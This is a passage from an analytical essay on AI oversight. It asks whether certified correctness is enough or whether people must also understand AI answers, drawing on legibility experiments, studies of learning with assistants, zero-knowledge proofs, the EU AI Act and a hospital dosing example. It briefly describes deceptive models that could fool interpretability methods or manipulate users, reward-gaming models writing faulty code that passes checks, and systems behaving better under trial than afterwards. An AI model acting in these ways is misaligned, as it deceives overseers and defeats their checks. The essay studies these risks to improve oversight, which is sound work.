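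The measure would be of most use to an overseer if it predicted whether a weak checker can catch errors. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by having small models judge whether complete chains of thought were correct, including some in which a larger model had planted a mistake. The answer depended on the subject:

- **Competition maths:** The small models' accusations were much more reliable for models that scored well on the measure. The correlation was 0.90 for planted mistakes and 0.87 for natural ones, though the second fell to 0.48 after the researchers allowed for length.
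- **Logic puzzles from law-school admission tests:** With planted mistakes, the accusations were again more reliable, but the small models did not catch a larger share of the mistakes.
- **Graduate-level science:** Once the researchers allowed for length, the measure predicted nothing.

Each correlation compares only about a dozen models, and no people took part. But the researchers' explanation for the pattern is plausible. A reader can check a calculation or a logical step by redoing it from what is on the page. But if a chain of thought gives a compound's boiling point, a reader who doesn't already know it has to look it up, however clearly the sentence is written.

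Common training methods don't seem to encourage this kind of legibility. Roytburg and her co-authors scored the chains with three reward models, which developers use during training to judge how good a text is. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relation to how much a chain helped a weaker model.

### Which mistakes a reader can catch

Both prover-verifier experiments used arithmetic problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to decide which solutions to reward. There is no answer key for whether an employee is fit to work at heights. Kirchner and his co-authors hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable solutions in subjects without them, but they trained on a single set of problems and did not test this. They also point out that some judgments, such as recognising a face, are hard to put into words.

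Even where an answer key exists, the training rewards text that lets one particular reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It can work well for that reader, as the 75 checkers showed. A letter about an employee's health is more like the science questions, because most of its possible errors are factual ones that the employer cannot check, however clear the reasoning.

The checkers were also instructed that they did not need to solve the problems themselves. The researchers measured how often the checkers judged a solution correctly and how long they took, but not whether they got better at solving such problems themselves after hours of reading worked solutions.

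## Does checkable reasoning leave people understanding more?

To find out whether the checkers had learnt any arithmetic, the researchers would have had to give them new problems without solutions. Philosophers who write about understanding have a fairly clear idea of what such a test should contain.

### Four abilities and how to test them

Suppose a physician tells an employer that an employee is fit to work at heights because her new medication controls her blackouts. The employer has a correct explanation and can repeat it word for word, but may have no idea what should happen if the employee misses two doses. Nearly all philosophers agree that a person can have a correct explanation without understanding it.

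According to the philosopher Alison Hills, people who understand why something is true grasp the connection between the reason and the conclusion well enough to use it. They can follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words and apply it to a new case. The philosopher Stephen Grimm adds that they can anticipate how a change in one factor would affect another. An experimenter can test each of these abilities with a task.

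| Ability | A test for the employer, without the AI system | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Find the step in an argument that doesn't follow | Check each step without seeing how they fit together |
| Give it in her own words | Tell a colleague why the employee is fit | Repeat phrases she remembers |
| Apply it to a new case | Decide about another employee with a similar history | Copy the verdict from the case she has seen |
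| Anticipate a change | Say what would follow if the employee stopped the medication | Guess that any bad news means "unfit" |

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) includes a realistic version of the second test. Participants write an email about a problem at work, some of them with an AI assistant. Then, without the assistant, they all explain the root cause to an imagined boss who hasn't read the email. Participants earn money for good answers, so they have a reason to try.

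### Being told why

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a person learns by being told. If a trustworthy physician tells the employer that the employee is fit, the employer can come to know it. Many philosophers think understanding is harder to pass on this way, because it involves abilities that a person doesn't gain by hearing a sentence. A child who is told that faulty wiring burnt the house down knows why it burnt down, but she can't say how to prevent the next fire.

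One reply is that this depends on the listener. An electrician who heard the same sentence would understand, because she already knows how wiring starts fires. A teacher can also say more than one sentence, set exercises and correct the answers. Some philosophers go further and say that understanding is just knowing the right explanation. On their view, the child lacks understanding only because nobody has told her enough.

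The dispute matters less for an overseer than it might seem, because both sides accept that a bare verdict isn't enough for understanding and that a listener's existing skills make a difference. A zero-knowledge proof is an extreme form of testimony because it comes with no reasons.

### Taking the assistant away

People can do well with an AI system's help and learn nothing from it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. Players with the assistant averaged 27.3 of the 64 discs at the end of the game, and the others averaged 21.5. When everyone played alone, the two groups' averages differed by a quarter of a disc, which could easily be due to chance.

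In some experiments, AI help made people perform worse once they no longer had it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school students. Students who could use GPT-4 (now an old model) did 48% better than the others in maths practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, about half of them with an assistant that would give them a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these than people who had worked alone throughout.

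But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, also describes one with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

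These experiments varied whether people had an assistant, not how checkable its reasoning was. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, came closer to that question by comparing how well people learnt from different models. Their 118 participants discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out a solution alone. People tended to do better after working with models that score well on standard benchmarks, but the relationship was inconsistent, and some models were far from the overall trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers would have to work on directly. Roytburg and colleagues found something similar when the reader was a small model.

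Even this design doesn't test everything in the table. A participant could take a good plan from the conversation and carry it out without being able to think of another.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

An overseer who certifies only answers will approve a system that is always right but always gives bad reasons. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how such a system affects its users. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first read a description of each style and classified six pictures alone. They then classified 12 more in one of four experimental groups, and finally another six alone.

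GPT-4o wrote the advice, and the researchers made sure that every answer was correct. The wrong explanations cited features of one of the other styles, but only features that participants couldn't disprove by looking at the picture. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

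| What participants received | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Change since the first test | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| The answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| The answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| The answer and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

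The results don't establish the abstract's claim that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task. People who had read wrong explanations were not significantly worse at classifying new buildings than any other group, and they had improved since the first test. They described the styles worse, but the difference was statistically significant only against people who had received answers without explanations.

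People who had read correct explanations improved by the same amount as people who had seen only the answers. They scored highest when working alone, but they had also started highest. Twelve labelled pictures may have been enough to teach people what each style looks like, especially since they could reread the descriptions at any time during the main task. This would also explain why people with wrong explanations classified buildings almost as well as the others but described the styles less well. They may have learnt to classify from the pictures and to describe the styles from the explanations. This is only a plausible reading, because there were 40 people in each group and six pictures in the final test.

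If it is right, an overseer could get opposite results from two reasonable tests of understanding. Testing people on new buildings would suggest that the wrong explanations did little harm, but asking them for an explanation would suggest that they had been misled.

Wrong explanations also made people less accurate while they still had the AI system. People who read wrong explanations answered correctly 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for people who read correct ones, even though the advice they received was always right. Some of those who read wrong explanations may have noticed that the explanation didn't fit.

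*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which most people who received a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Certification could strengthen this tendency, because people who know an answer is certified have less reason to suspect its explanation. Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper are in this position, since Lean has checked the theorem but not every argument in the paper.

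### Learning from a system and learning when to follow it

Someone who works with an AI system for a long time can learn both about the subject and about how much weight to give the system's advice. Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these two kinds of learning in an experiment where 288 people predicted house prices with a model's help. Only some participants could see the model's rule, and the rules varied in complexity.

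People learnt most about house prices when they could see the model's rule, especially if it used few factors, and they later made better predictions alone. When the rule was hidden or more complicated, they were less likely to dismiss good advice. The best design for joint predictions therefore depended on the person. Weak predictors did best with a visible rule of moderate complexity, while strong predictors did best with a hidden one because they had less to learn about houses and were more likely to ignore the model.

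An overseer who measured only the quality of joint decisions might therefore hide the rule from experts. That would be reasonable as long as the model's influence was justified, but the experts would have little way of noticing if the model got worse.

Explanations can also raise scores for joint decisions without helping people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably change how often they rejected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The study's overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, but its authors warn that this isn't evidence that people got better at spotting mistakes.

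### What four grandmasters learnt from AlphaZero

Most experiments on learning from AI teach people things that other people already know. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that might be new to everyone. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, an AI that plays chess, for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

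To find concepts that a pupil could learn, the researchers taught candidate concepts by example to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, then tested it on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these seemed to be present in human games already.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero chose in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

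In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour left a weakness near the opponent's king that later made a queen sacrifice possible. After studying the line, the grandmaster explained in writing why the detour was better, then applied the reasoning to new positions. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on this concept, but found two in the four new ones.

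AlphaZero had given only moves, with no explanation in words. The grandmasters could learn from the moves because they could check each line themselves and work out its purpose, much as the electrician can make sense of "faulty wiring". Three of the four were among the best players in the world, with ratings between 2700 and 2800, and a club player who studied the same lines might have learnt nothing.

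The evidence is encouraging but thin. The study had no comparison group that tried the new puzzles without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. On another concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed one afterwards. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more.

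### A model that studies its pupil

A human tutor would have noticed which grandmaster was struggling and chosen the next puzzle accordingly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should teach people in this way about how the models work. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user better understand the model. Most other interpretability research treats the model as an object to inspect.

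Kim and her co-authors suggest testing users' understanding of a model by asking them to predict its behaviour. If a model teaches someone its criteria for a good answer, the experimenter can show them new answers, ask which ones the model would rate highly, and compare the predictions with the model's actual ratings. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested whether such understanding carries over to a related system, for example from a model of heart-disease risk to a model of diabetes risk. People understood the second model best when the explanation related its factors to those of the first, though they found this kind of explanation more demanding.

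The proposal has practical problems. Each user's replies steer the conversation, so no two people get the same lesson, and researchers will find it hard to repeat an experiment or identify what made it work. Models also often can't accurately explain their own behavior, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of grammar.

A more serious problem for oversight is that the method depends on a cooperative teacher. Kim and her co-authors warn that it may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They also note that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in unwanted ways. If a system can identify what an employer doesn't understand about blackouts, it can explain that point more carefully, but it can also pick the false statement she would be least likely to question.

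They suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers can see. They leave this for future work and report no experiments.

### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists have long had reasons to distrust people's reports of their own understanding, so an overseer who asks people whether they have understood, instead of testing them, may be misled. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people feel they know how bicycles and zips work until they are asked to explain the mechanism in detail. It also describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt that they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.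 *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that this happens because people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or have only read a fluent one.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) looked for this effect in 85 people, most of them students, who used a chatbot to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used versions that asked them to explain each answer back, presented counterarguments, or gave hints instead of solutions.

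On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. This fits the idea that explaining something reveals gaps in one's knowledge, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. In places, the paper makes the contrast between ratings and scores look larger by pairing the 4.65 rating with a score of 1.40 from the puzzle. The firmest result is that hints led to much better puzzle scores than the ordinary chatbot did.

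AI help doesn't always make people's confidence less accurate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with a language model and about 35% of the time without one. Both groups were badly overconfident, but people with the model were less so. They had the model when they answered, though, so their confidence was partly confidence in the model. Similarly, an employer who says she understands a letter about an employee may mean only that she trusts whoever wrote it.

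### Could an overseer require it?

Requiring an AI system's explanations to leave people with more understanding would take a test that works outside the laboratory. Existing methods are probably good enough for comparing whole systems. An overseer could give one group of people the system's answers alone and another group the answers with explanations, then remove the system and test both groups on new cases. If each person attempts one case, the overseer needs about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 70%. A trial of that size is affordable for a product that thousands of hospitals will use.

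The overseer also has to know the right answers to the new cases. This is easy if the aim is to understand the system, because the system's verdicts are the right answers. An experimenter can change one fact in an employee's record, ask the employer what the system will conclude, and then run the system to check. The experimenter has to choose the cases carefully, because an employer who always predicts "fit" will be right 90% of the time if the system passes 90% of employees. If the aim is to understand medicine, the system's verdicts aren't enough, and nobody can mark the test unless someone can establish independently who was fit to work.

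Developers may also learn to pass the test without meeting its purpose. A model rewarded when people answer the test questions correctly could coach them for those questions, much as models rewarded for approval learnt to write faulty programs that passed people's simple checks. Secret questions that change often would help, but not against a system that behaves one way on every case the experimenter tries and another way elsewhere, because people could predict its behaviour in every test case and still misunderstand it.

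Testing whether one person has understood one answer is harder still. An employer who guesses has a one-in-eight chance of answering three yes-or-no questions about a letter correctly. Ten questions would reduce the chance to about one in a thousand, but someone would have to write ten good questions about every employee and know the answers.

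## Should oversight require understanding as well as verified correctness?

An overseer with a reliable check can obtain a certificate, meaning a verified proof, zero-knowledge or not, that a stated claim is true. The overseer could act on the certificate alone or also require that somebody understand the answer. Testing people's understanding takes time and money, so the overseer needs a reason to require it.

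### Reasons to require understanding

A certificate is only as useful as the claim it proves, and somebody has to choose that claim. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) points out that the parties to a zero-knowledge proof must agree on the claim in advance and turn it into a program. This is hard if, for example, a software company wants to convince a possible buyer that its secret algorithm is novel. No program tests for novelty, so the company might instead prove that its algorithm differs enough from a list of known ones. Somebody still has to draw up the list and decide how to measure the difference.

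But choosing a claim to verify requires understanding the problem, not the answer. The experts who wrote the Riemann Hypothesis into Mathlib didn't know how to prove it. Bamberger and colleagues see an advantage in having to be exact, because regulators then have to settle policy choices that they might otherwise leave to whoever maintains the software. The argument for requiring understanding is stronger where people realise what they should have asked for only when they see the answer. For example, a hospital might ask an AI system for the discharge rule with the fewest readmissions, and think to exclude rules that keep patients in for an extra month only after the system proposes one.

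Understanding also helps people notice harms that nobody thought to rule out. In 2011 New York City's medical examiner began using a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. Courts relied on a state commission's approval of the program, and the examiner's office refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to disclose it. An expert for the defence then found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without alerting the user, and argued that someone must have added it after the approval. The discovery may have cast doubt on thousands of cases.

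Bamberger and colleagues describe how a zero-knowledge proof could guard against such a change in a secret program. The regulator signs the approved program. The prosecution then proves that a program with a valid signature, run on the DNA data, gives the result it is presenting in court. An altered program would have no valid signature. But if the function had been in the program from the start, the proof would still have succeeded, because nobody had thought to ask whether the program discarded data. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing less can make auditing harder and prevent chance discoveries. Still, the case supports only a limited requirement for understanding, since one expert with access to the code was enough and the judge and jury didn't have to follow it.

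A certificate covers only the circumstances stated in its claim, whereas someone who knows why an answer is right can often tell whether it still holds when circumstances change. An overseer could instead ask for a new certificate, which may take less work than teaching someone why the answer is right. But somebody must first notice that a relevant circumstance has changed, and they may need to understand the answer to know which circumstances are relevant.

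People may also need to know the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. Suppose an AI system declares an employee unfit to work at heights. A certificate could help her by proving that her employer applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. But the system may have applied that rule to someone else's records. Bamberger and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't establish that the hidden data belong to the case in question, so the parties need another safeguard, such as an auditor or a court order. If the employee learns that the decision depended on a blackout in March, she can reply that she didn't have one. To do this, she needs to know which facts the system used, but she doesn't need to understand the model.

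Kim and colleagues worry that people will fall further behind AI systems, and want to use the present period, while models are still largely cooperative, to catch up. Oversight schemes do need some people to keep up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The argument assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. If people can no longer make those judgments, training that depends on them will fail too.

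But requiring an explanation of every decision may be a poor way to preserve that ability. The experiments on learning from AI gave mixed results, and professions usually maintain their expertise by training some people thoroughly rather than teaching everyone a little about each case.

### Reasons not to require it

People rely safely on many medicines and machines that they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. People can also discover unexpected harms without understanding how they arise. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 the doctors William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany linked it to severe birth defects after noticing unusual numbers of cases. Researchers did not identify the main protein involved until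 2010.

But by the time the two doctors raised the alarm, the drug had already harmed thousands of children. Watching for harm is a better substitute for understanding when the harm appears quickly and people can reverse it. A capable AI system might also behave better during a trial than afterwards, which a pill can't do. The comparison with machines shows only that not everybody has to understand, because airline passengers who don't understand the aircraft rely on engineers who do.

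Another objection is that human attention is scarce. If an AI system makes 200 recommendations a day and a clinician needs 20 minutes to understand each one, the hospital needs more than eight people who do nothing else. Buhl and colleagues describe a setting in which an AI agent might work for 12 hours in a sealed data centre, do what would take people one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. People who had to understand everything would either delay the work or skim it.

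This is a good argument against requiring people to understand every answer equally well, but a weaker one against choosing which answers they should understand. A dosing rule may govern thousands of prescriptions, so an hour spent understanding the rule does far more good than an hour spent understanding one prescription.

Explanations also give an AI system a way to persuade people. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a copy of the system that answers developers' questions but can't run code. This copy could influence the world only through persuasion, so the company would log its conversations and monitor them for attempts at manipulation. A certificate restricts the system much further, since a program reads the proof and the judge learns only whether it passed. Restricting what judges hear can protect them. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems lost their advantage over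 coached debaters when researchers limited the length and speed of their messages.

An AI system that chooses which claims to certify can still mislead an overseer. It could prove ten true statements about a treatment and leave out the one that matters, much as the dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's tests combined correct claims to give a false impression. An overseer can prevent this by deciding beforehand which claims must be proved, but that takes someone who understands the problem. An overseer who sees only "pass" or "fail" also gets no warning about risks outside the claim, even if they appear in the AI system's working.

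### Secrets worth keeping

A requirement to explain can also conflict with good reasons for secrecy, such as privacy. Chiesa and colleagues list recent leaks of data people had entrusted to AI systems. The AI company DeepSeek left a database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the public. Data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts containing patient information from healthcare workers.

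Businesses also have secrets to protect. TargetSmart, an American political data company, showed its source code and client information to a firm that had expressed interest in funding a deal. TargetSmart later alleged in court that the firm represented its main competitor and had leaked the information to that competitor.

Some checks depend on secrecy. If the American tax authority, the IRS, published how it selects organisations for audit, tax cheats could avoid the triggers. But the public has reason to want evidence that selection is fair, because a government report in 2013 found that the IRS had picked out applications for closer review by looking for phrases such as "tea party" in organisations' names. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a review board publish a procedure for certifying selection programs. Each audit would come with a zero-knowledge proof that a certified program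 had made the selection. The public could debate the certification procedure without seeing the program.

An organisation can easily claim to need secrecy, and outsiders find such claims hard to assess. New York's medical examiner called its DNA program proprietary, but Caproni ruled that the office had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code. Bamberger and colleagues warn that easily produced zero-knowledge proofs might encourage organisations to hide information they could safely disclose.

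Secrecy meant to protect people can also harm them. A lender that never collects data on applicants' race can't deliberately use those data to discriminate, but investigators will struggle to find out whether its decisions disadvantage one group. Bamberger and colleagues would therefore ask what the secrecy is worth and which chance discoveries it might prevent before replacing full disclosure with a proof.

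Even legitimate secrecy rarely requires keeping information from everyone. Caproni's order allowed the defence to examine the DNA program under restrictions on what it could pass on, and an occupational physician can read medical records that an employer can't. In such cases an overseer can keep the reasoning from most people and still require that someone qualified understand it. That requirement is harder to justify for dangerous information, such as the attack circuit that Google withheld, because each additional reader could leak it.

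### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. This requires them to be able to understand the system, but not to follow the reasoning behind each answer. The article also doesn't prescribe a test of whether they understand the system.

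Article 86 gives a right to people affected by individual decisions. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the text. The right applies when all of the following are true:

- An organisation has made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The right excludes the systems in point 2 of that list, which concerns critical infrastructure.
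- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act allows exceptions under other laws. A certificate alone would hardly meet the duty to explain, but an organisation could meet it without revealing the model's full reasoning or checking that the person had understood.

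If the Act covers the employee's assessment, her employer could owe her an explanation based on medical records that it has no right to see. The clinic could solve this by giving her the explanation directly, since it doesn't need to keep her own records secret from her.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026 but generally kept the Act's main application date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Data Protection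 Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also postponed the separate duty of organisations using high-risk systems to provide competent human oversight.

Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Article 113 doesn't specify how to treat requests for an explanation made before then.

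The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that already applied. Organisations had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because EU legislators concluded that a strict duty to ensure sufficient knowledge didn't suit every organisation.

### One dosing rule, three designs

Suppose an AI system recommends that a hospital change its dosing rule for an antibiotic cleared by the kidneys. The present rule sets the dose by body weight. The new rule sets it in proportion to the patient's estimated kidney function, calculated from the level of creatinine in the blood. Muscles produce creatinine as waste and the kidneys remove it, so a high level usually means the kidneys are working poorly. The hospital and its figures are imaginary, but the pharmacology is standard.

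Once a patient has been on the drug for a while,

average blood level = dosing rate ÷ clearance,

where clearance measures how fast the kidneys remove the drug. Frail patients with little muscle produce little creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. If the estimated clearance is twice the true clearance, the rule prescribes twice the right dose, and the drug reaches twice the intended level.

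In the first design, the hospital's medicines committee receives only a certificate. It shows that the new rule would have kept predicted blood levels in the target range for 90% of 20,000 past patients, compared with 75% under the present rule. The hospital can check this itself using the patients' records, and can prove it in zero knowledge to a regulator that isn't allowed to see them.

The certificate rules out false reporting and calculation errors. Someone has to write the checking program, but rerunning it takes almost no effort. However, the program predicts blood levels from the same creatinine estimate that the rule uses, so it counts frail patients as correctly dosed. The claim about predicted levels is true, but the rule would still overdose those patients.

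The second design adds two pages of reasons. A pharmacist who reads that the rule relies on creatinine may well think of frail patients. If the text says only that doses "follow kidney function", she may not think of them unless she compares the text with the rule. She can do that here because the rule is a short formula, but if it were a large neural network, she would have to take the text on trust. Reading and discussing the reasons might take six committee members two hours each, and the developer might have to give up some accuracy for legibility (the "legibility tax"). Reasons can also make a committee more willing to agree without measurably helping it reject bad advice, as happened in one of the earlier experiments.

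The third design also tests the people responsible for the rule, without the AI system. They might have to say what the rule would prescribe for an 85-year-old with little muscle and a normal creatinine reading, and whether that dose would be right. They might also have to say what would happen if the laboratory adopted a method that gave creatinine readings 20% lower. In a common formula, the estimate is inversely proportional to the reading, so doses would rise by 25%. The certificate would still be valid for the old records and would not reveal the change.

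To mark answers about whether the dose is right, the hospital needs independent evidence, such as blood levels that staff have measured in similar patients.

| What goes wrong | Certificate only | Certificate and reasons | Certificate, reasons and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system misreports how the rule performs on past records | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The rule overdoses frail patients | Misses it | Catches it if a reader makes the connection | More likely to catch it, especially if a question covers frailty |
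| The laboratory later changes its method | Misses it | Catches it if someone remembers the reasons | More likely to catch it while the people who passed still work there |
| The reasons are persuasive but wrong | Doesn't arise | Often misses it | Catches it if independent evidence contradicts their answers |
| The drug has a harmful effect that nobody could have predicted | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

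A specialist might need two days to write the test, and each person an hour to take it, and the hospital would have to repeat it as staff leave. The delay could matter more than the staff time. If the hospital gives the antibiotic to 100 patients a week, then by the certificate's figures the new rule would put about 15 more of them in the target range each week. Four weeks of reading and testing would therefore mean about 60 fewer patients in that range.

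But if 2.5% of patients are frail and nobody notices the problem, the flawed rule would overdose about 130 people in a year. If the hospital considers an overdose ten times as bad as an ordinary dose outside the target range, the four-week delay is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 5% chance of exposing a flaw of this size.

The hospital could also introduce the rule and measure the blood levels of the first 100 patients. There is about a 92% chance that at least one would be frail, so an overdose would probably show up, but only after a patient had received it. Staff might dismiss a single high reading as a laboratory error, whereas someone who understood the rule would be more likely to recognise the cause.

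The third design seems worthwhile for the few people who approve and maintain this rule. The doctors who prescribe by the rule could rely on them, as airline passengers rely on engineers. A certificate could be enough for a recommendation that affects one patient for one day, if a blood test would reveal a mistake before it did any harm.
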